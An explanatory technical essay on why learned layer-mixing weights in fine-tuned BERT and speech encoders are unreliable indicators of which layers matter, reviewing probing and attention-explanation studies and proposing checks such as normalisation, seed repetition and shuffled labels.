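Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT-base with a scalar mix and finds a weight of 0.6 on layer 12. Layer 12 may not be the layer that contributes the most to classification. The weight could be large because the layer's vectors are unusually short, because training arbitrarily favored layer 12 over an equally good layer 11, or because layer 12 passes on what lower layers computed. Training the gate together with the encoder can even create the difference between layers that the weight seems to reflect.

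### Hidden states of different lengths

The head receives each hidden state multiplied by its weight, so a layer's influence depends on both the weight and the hidden state. If two layers have hidden states that point in the same direction and carry the same signal, but one has a norm (length) of 10 and the other a norm of 2, they contribute equally when 10s₁ = 2s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are their weights. Since the weights sum to 1, s₁ = 1/6 and s₂ = 5/6. Each layer then contributes about 1.67, so the second has the same influence as the first despite having five times the weight.

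Training can favour a layer with long vectors as well as one with short vectors. If two layers' vectors point in the same direction and have norms of 2 and 10, mixing them with equal weights gives a vector with a norm of 6. When a stronger signal lowers the loss, training moves weight towards the layer with a norm of 10. Differences in scale can therefore inflate the weight of either layer.

In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz and colleagues measured the norms of 500 tokens at every layer of BERT and XLNet, averaging over three runs. BERT's norms stayed about the same across layers, as expected of a model that normalises each layer's output, but XLNet's embeddings had far smaller norms than its later hidden states. An earlier study had found a large mixing weight on those embeddings in a coreference task and concluded that XLNet relied heavily on them.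 Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the large weight compensated for the embeddings' small norms. They add that even BERT's small differences in norm might affect its mixing weights.

One remedy is to normalise every layer's vectors before mixing them, which Fayyaz and colleagues tried in an appendix. For their main comparison they gave up mixing weights and probed each layer separately, using a measure called minimum description length. It treats the hidden states as an aid to sending labels in as few bits as possible. Sending N labels from K equally likely classes takes N log₂ K bits. A probe that predicts the labels shortens the message, and the saving is

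compression = N log₂ K / (bits needed with the probe)

They counted those bits by training the probe on larger and larger portions of the data and adding up its prediction losses along the way. A probe therefore scores better if it learns quickly, as well as if it ends up accurate. For 1,000 labels from two classes, a message of 250 bits would give a compression of 4, and a probe that guesses would give a compression of 1. The table shows some of their results for labelling grammatical links between words.

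| Layer | BERT, pre-trained | BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | XLNet, pre-trained | XLNet, fine-tuned on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.99 | 6.04 | 5.01 | 5.03 |
| 4 | 12.75 | 12.12 | 13.98 | 13.14 |
| 8 | 15.25 | 13.61 | 13.30 | 12.19 |
| 12 | 11.06 | 9.76 | 7.26 | 3.08 |

On this task, pre-trained XLNet's embeddings score lower than any of its later layers, so a large weight on them would emphasize the least informative part of the model. These are probe results, however, so the model may not use the information that the probes detect.

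Fayyaz and colleagues also summarised each model with a centre of gravity, using compression in place of the mixing weights. Every layer achieves some compression, so the average stays near the middle of the network and hides most of the difference between the models. For grammatical links, their figures give a centre of about 6.5 for pre-trained BERT and 6.1 for XLNet, while a model with equal compression in every layer would have a centre of 6.0.

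Some studies correct only partly for scale. In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (2024), Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues compared speech networks, some of which produce vectors with different numbers of dimensions at different depths. In those networks, a trainable matrix converts each layer's output to a common number of dimensions before the mixing. They multiplied each mixing weight by the matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This accounts for a matrix that enlarges its input, but not for the length of the input itself. A matrix can also have large entries that the hidden states rarely activate. Measuring the average length of the vector each layer adds to the mixture would account for both problems.

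### Layers that can replace each other

In the invented four-layer classifier, any split of the weight among layers 2, 3 and 4 gave identical predictions. Real neighbouring layers differ a little, but very different weights can still give nearly the same predictions. Suppose a two-class sentiment head scores "favourable" 3.0 higher than "unfavourable" from the hidden state after layer 11, and 3.2 higher from the one after layer 12. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a difference of 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 3.02, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 3.18. A developer who got the first weights would report that layer 11 dominates, and one who got the second would report that layer 12 does, although their classifiers would almost always agree.

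Moving 80% of the weight from one layer to the other changes the probability of "favourable" by 0.7 percentage points, from 95.3% to 96.0%. The training examples therefore provide very little evidence about which weighting is right, so the starting values and the order of the batches can determine which one the model learns.

Redundancy can also make important information look unimportant. If six similar layers each have 10% of the weight and a distinctive seventh has 40%, the seventh looks four times as important as any of the others. But if all seven layers' vectors have similar lengths, the head gets more of its input from what the six similar layers have in common. Where CKA shows a block of similar layers, as it did in fine-tuned RoBERTa, the total weight on the block should be more stable than the weight on any layer within it.

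### What lower layers have already added

A mixing weight applies to a whole hidden state, which includes what earlier layers wrote. Leave out normalisation and write d_k for the update of layer k. The hidden state after layer ℓ is then

h_ℓ = h₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_ℓ

The update of layer k appears in the hidden state after layer k and in every later one. Because the weights sum to 1, the mixture (with γ = 1) is

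z = h₀ + Σ_k C_k d_k, with C_k = s_k + s_{k+1} + … + s₁₂

So the effective weight on a layer's update is the sum of the weights for that layer and every layer above it. Two sets of weights for a four-layer model show the consequence.

| Layer | Weight, first model | How much the update counts | Weight, second model | How much the update counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
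| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first model, layer 4 has by far the largest weight, but its own update counts less than any other. Its weight mostly reflects the contributions of the layers below. If all the weight is on the last layer, every layer's update counts fully, and the mixture is just the last hidden state, which is what an ordinary classifier uses. Such a gate would put 100% on layer 12 of a BERT model even if the label came entirely from layer 5.

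The formula also implies that the mixing weight of layer k is C_k − C_{k+1}, which is how much more the update of layer k counts than the update of layer k + 1. A large weight on layer 8 therefore means that the update of layer 9 counts much less in the head's input than the update of layer 8. This suggests that layer 9 adds something unhelpful, but it doesn't show that layer 8 is the source of the evidence.

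BERT's normalisation changes how much each layer's update contributes to the mixture. If each later layer multiplied earlier contributions by 0.8, putting all the weight on layer 12 would multiply layer 12's update by 1 and layer 1's by 0.8¹¹, or about 0.09, so the earliest update would no longer count the most. But these factors cover only direct contributions to the mixture. Layer 1 also influences the updates that later layers compute from its output, and the mixing weights don't include that influence.

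### A gate that trains its own layers

When a gate trains together with the encoder, its weights also determine how strongly the training signal from the head affects each layer. A small calculation shows how a layer that gets a larger weight by chance can then become more useful for classification.

Suppose two layers each give a label number of 1, and training can adjust each number separately. The layers' weights start at 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose also that the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixture is −1, and that γ and the learning rate are both 1.

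1. Each layer's number grows in proportion to its weight, to 1.6 and 1.4.
2. The mixture is now 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 1.52. The first layer is above this average and the second is below it.
3. The next update to the gate therefore favours the first layer, and its weight rises from 0.60 to 0.62.

The first layer now contains more label evidence, and a probe would confirm this. If the starting weights had been swapped, the second layer would have gained the advantage instead. The final weights may accurately describe the trained model, but they don't show which layers would have held the evidence if BERT had been fine-tuned without the gate.

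Results from speech recognition suggest that the readout can greatly change the outcome of fine-tuning. In *VARAN*, Diatlova, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned speech encoders with two readouts, a head on the last layer and a learned weighted sum of the layers. They tried each readout with nearly all the parameters trainable and with LoRA, which trains only small corrections.

| Model, task and measure | Trainable | Last layer | Weighted sum |
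|---|---|---|---|
| Data2Vec Base, transcription, word error rate | nearly everything | 33.5% | 79.2% |
| Data2Vec Base, transcription, word error rate | LoRA | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| Data2Vec Large, emotion, accuracy | nearly everything | 39% | 73% |
| Data2Vec Large, emotion, accuracy | LoRA | 40% | 66% |

On transcription, the weighted sum did much worse than the last layer when nearly everything was trainable, and only slightly worse with LoRA. Diatlova and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning may concentrate knowledge in the last layer, so that mixing layers would add little. An error rate of 79% looks more like failed training than a difference in where knowledge sits, and the paper doesn't report the spread between runs. In either case, adding the gate clearly does more than measure the ordinary fine-tuned model, since the model with the gate was right almost twice as often on emotion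 recognition.

### Weights and single-layer scores in speech models

The most direct test of layer weights compares them with the accuracy of each layer on its own. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on SUPERB, a set of 15 speech tasks. For each task, a small network is trained on a softmax-weighted mixture of a frozen encoder's layers. With the encoder wav2vec 2.0 Base, accuracy at identifying speakers was 45.6% from the last layer and 75.2% from the mixture.

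Differences in scale between layers badly distorted some of the weights. In the large versions of three encoders, the last layer had tiny values and an extremely large weight. The last layer of wav2vec 2.0 also turned out to hold little useful information. Yang and colleagues infer that the weights both even out the scales of the layers and pick out the informative ones. Another possible explanation is that the large weight reduces the size of the whole mixture. The weights must sum to 1, and the SUPERB formula has no separate factor for that size, so putting more weight on a layer with tiny values shrinks the contribution of the other layers.

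They normalised each layer before mixing to remove the effect of scale, and task performance did not change. They then trained the task networks on single layers, using only the odd-numbered ones to save computation, and calculated the rank correlation between the layers' weights and their scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the layers have the same order by weight as by score.

| Task | Rank correlation | p-value |
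|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech sounds | 0.393 | 0.031 |
| Identifying the speaker | 0.494 | 0.007 |
| Recognising emotion | 0.371 | 0.041 |
| Converting one voice to another | −0.693 | rounds to 0 |
| Removing noise from speech | 0.711 | rounds to 0 |

Four of the five correlations between layer weight and performance are positive, and all four pass the usual 5% threshold for significance, so on most of these tasks a layer with a high weight tended to be somewhat better. That threshold is probably too lenient here. A correlation of 0.393 with a p-value of 0.031 implies about 30 pairs of weights and scores, so the calculation must combine layers from more than one encoder, and neighbouring layers in the same encoder are not independent observations. Even so, Yang and colleagues' conclusion that layer weights "are not informative" is stronger than these results support, and *VARAN* repeats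 the even stronger claim that the weights don't correlate with performance.

The tendency is too weak for choosing or ranking individual layers. In speaker identification, the layer with the largest weight was not the best layer in either of the encoders the paper plots, wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large. The weights also jumped between neighbouring layers while the single-layer scores changed smoothly.

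Even if the weights worked as intended, they would probably not correlate perfectly with single-layer scores, because a score measures what a layer can do alone, while a weight depends on what the layer adds to the others. The second-best layer may need almost no weight if it duplicates the best one. The low correlations therefore show that weights can't replace single-layer scores, but they don't show whether the mixtures themselves were poor.

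In voice conversion, the learned weights were a misleading guide to which layers were useful. The system learns to rebuild recordings of one target speaker from the encoder's hidden states. In testing, it receives recordings of other people and must reproduce their words in the target's voice. Layers that preserve details of the speaker's voice can help during training, when the input and output voices are the same, but in testing those details make the output sound more like the wrong person. Training sets the weights to reduce the training loss, so they can favour a layer that does badly on new material. A sentiment gate could go wrong in the same way if its training reviews contained a shortcut, such as a star rating in the text, that was easiest to read from one layer.

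These are frozen speech encoders, and the correlations may be quite different in a fine-tuned BERT.

### Favoured layers in pre-trained BERT

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the claim by Tenney and colleagues that BERT-large handles language tasks in the traditional order. They correlated each task's position in that order with its centre of gravity, computed from the mixing weights. The correlation was only 0.319 (p = 0.44). The weights alone therefore give little support for the traditional order, but they don't refute it. With eight tasks, the usual 95% interval around 0.319 runs from about −0.5 to 0.84, and two of the eight had nearly uniform weights.

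The expected layer, which is calculated from the cumulative scores, correlated with the order at 0.933. Niu and colleagues argue that this figure is misleading because the expected layer rises when a task's gains spread over many layers, even if no upper layer is especially important. If all of a task's gain comes from layer 1 of 24, its expected layer is 1. If half the gain comes from layer 1 and the other half is spread evenly over all 24 layers, the expected layer is 6.75, although layer 1 still matters far more than any other. In BERT-large, the gain from adding a layer peaked within the first four layers on all eight tasks, and at layer 1 on six of them. Niu and colleagues conclude that the evidence is equally consistent with surface, grammatical and semantic information running in parallel through the network, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

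They then built a probe of their own, GridLoc, and applied it to frozen BERT-base. It works in three steps:

1. At each layer, a small recurrent network gives every token a weight, and the probe averages the layer's hidden states with these weights. This leaves one vector per layer.
2. A softmax gives each of these vectors a weight, and the probe averages them in turn.
3. A small classifier predicts the answer from the result.

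GridLoc's layer weights can differ for each sentence, unlike those of a scalar mix. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the ten sentence tasks that Jawahar and colleagues used, with 20 random seeds and 30 passes over the data for each.

The layer with the most weight was unstable. On the task of spotting disturbed word order, it varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers under one seed and 0.78 under another. Layer 12 had the most weight for many sentences under the first seed, but not under the second. Across the tasks, the standard deviation between sentences ranged from 0.58 layers for the depth of the syntax tree to 2.36 for tense. In one run on the task of spotting replaced words, the average weights kept changing until about the fifteenth pass over the data, whereas most fine-tuning of BERT stops after three or four.

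Averaging over sentences can thus produce a weight profile that fits few of them. GridLoc was far more consistent in which tokens it focused on. For almost every sentence, it focused on the same word at every layer, usually one obviously related to the task, such as the verb for identifying tense.

Niu and colleagues nevertheless prefer probes that learn layer weights to probes that compare accuracies, because accuracy often differs very little between layers. On the tense task, the gap between layers 6 and 11 was only 0.3 percentage points. They also argue that learned weights avoid overfitting because the weights are not what training optimises, and that attention has "generally proven to be a good indicator of feature-importance".

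The objection to accuracy is fair, but the defence of weights is weaker. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the same loss as the rest of the probe, so they can also fit chance patterns in the training data. GridLoc's weights vary between seeds, as one would expect if the task didn't determine them. The GridLoc paper cites two papers for its claim about attention, and one of these is more guarded than the citation suggests.

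### The dispute over attention as explanation

That paper is part of a debate over whether attention weights on words explain a classifier's predictions. A scalar mix uses a simpler version of the same mechanism to weight layers instead of words, so many of the arguments apply to it too.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested classifiers in which a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. An attention layer then averages these states with learned weights. They argued that if the weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction.

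Neither held consistently. On IMDb, the attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with a measure based on gradients and about 0.3 with one based on deleting each word. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the difference, because the hidden state for one word can contain information from all the others. Residual connections create the same problem for layers, because the weight on layer 12 also applies to what layers 1 to 11 added.

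They also searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In a negative film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and get the same output. An exception was a model that identified diabetes from patient records. A few words strongly indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction. By analogy, a layer weight should be most meaningful when only one layer contains information about the label, which is unlikely in a network where each layer copies most of its contents to the next.

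Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that this search changes the weights separately for each text and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, even though the rest was trained together with the component that computes the weights. They also argue that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. For a fairer test, they trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights. On IMDb, one such model had very different weights and scored an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original.

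The imitation succeeded, but its weights were of little use in another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested several sets of weights by holding each set fixed while training a simple classifier that processes each word separately.

| Source of the word weights | SST, F1 | IMDb, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original recurrent model | 0.824 | 0.905 |
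| Taken from the imitating model | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter that the imitating model's weights had not. But Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a model can reach the same predictions with other weights, and they warn researchers against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. They recommend first checking whether learned weights are needed. Fixing the attention to equal weights lowered F1 from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news dataset. They dropped the news data from their later tests because attention can't explain a result that doesn't depend on it.

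Whether attention weights appear to matter can also depend on how a model was trained. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that extra regularisation made similar classifiers more sensitive to having their attention weights shuffled or made equal, while their ordinary scores stayed about the same. Tests on two similarly accurate classifiers could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the weights matter.

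Layer weights differ from word weights in ways that help both sides, but on balance the argument that other weights would have worked equally well is probably stronger for layers. A scalar mix for BERT-base has only 13 weights, and they are the same for every text, so nobody can pick a convenient new set for each review. This weakens Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about too much freedom. Their complaint about separating the weights from the component that computes them hardly applies, because the weights come from 13 free parameters. Neighbouring layers are also unusually interchangeable.

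Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests can be applied to layer weights with little change. A developer can train the classifier with equal layer weights, repeat the training with several seeds, and give the learned weights to a new head on a frozen encoder. If equal weights work just as well in the new head, there is no special reason to think the learned weights identify the important layers. The ELMo results already suggest this, since nearly equal weights kept much of the gain.

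### What a layer weight can support

With a linear head, the score for a class is exactly the sum of one part for each hidden state, plus a constant. If c is the head's row of parameters for that class, the part for layer ℓ is γ s_ℓ c · h_ℓ. This part already accounts for the length of the hidden state, so it is better to report than the weight. In the opening example, with norms of 10 and 2 and weights of 1/6 and 5/6, it would be the same for both layers. It justifies a statement such as "on these reviews, half of the score came directly from the hidden state after layer 12".

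Comparing layer weights between two tasks is also somewhat safer than making a claim about one task. If two gates use the same frozen encoder on the same texts, any differences in scale between the layers affect both gates. A clear and repeatable difference between their weights must then come from the tasks or from how training went.

People usually want to claim that a sentiment classifier reaches its decision in the upper layers, or that fine-tuning moved the decision there. The weights are only initial evidence for either claim, and each of the following checks could overturn it.

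| Check | Result that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|
| Normalise each layer's hidden states before mixing | the favoured layer changes |
| Repeat with several seeds and several starting weights | the favoured layer changes, or the weights stay near their starting values |
| Train a separate head on each layer of the same frozen encoder | other layers do as well as the favoured one |
| Remove the favoured layer without retraining, then with it | accuracy falls no more than when a layer with little weight is removed |
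| Train the gate on shuffled labels | the weights look the same as with real labels |
| Train the same gate on the pre-trained encoder | the upper layers were already favoured before fine-tuning |

For the removal test, the developer has to bypass the layer's update, because later layers would still use its output if only its mixing weight were set to zero. Suppose accuracy falls from 93% to 80% after the bypass and returns to 93% when the model is retrained with the layer still bypassed. Then the finished classifier depended on the layer, or at least worked badly without it, but a model can learn the task without it.

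Shuffled labels control for properties of the hidden states that are unrelated to sentiment. A developer assigns the labels to reviews at random, keeps the encoder frozen, and trains a new gate and head. The head can still memorise some reviews, using whichever layers make individual reviews easiest to tell apart. If the gate favours layers 10 to 12 with shuffled labels too, the same preference with real labels is not evidence about sentiment.

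The last check works best with three gates. The first is trained on the outputs of the frozen pre-trained encoder, the second on those of an encoder fine-tuned in the ordinary way and then frozen, and the third together with its encoder. A difference between the first two shows what ordinary fine-tuning changed, although it will be biased towards layer 12, because ordinary fine-tuning trains that layer's output to suit a classification head. If the third gate gives more weight to different layers than the second does, this is probably because training with a gate produced a different classifier.
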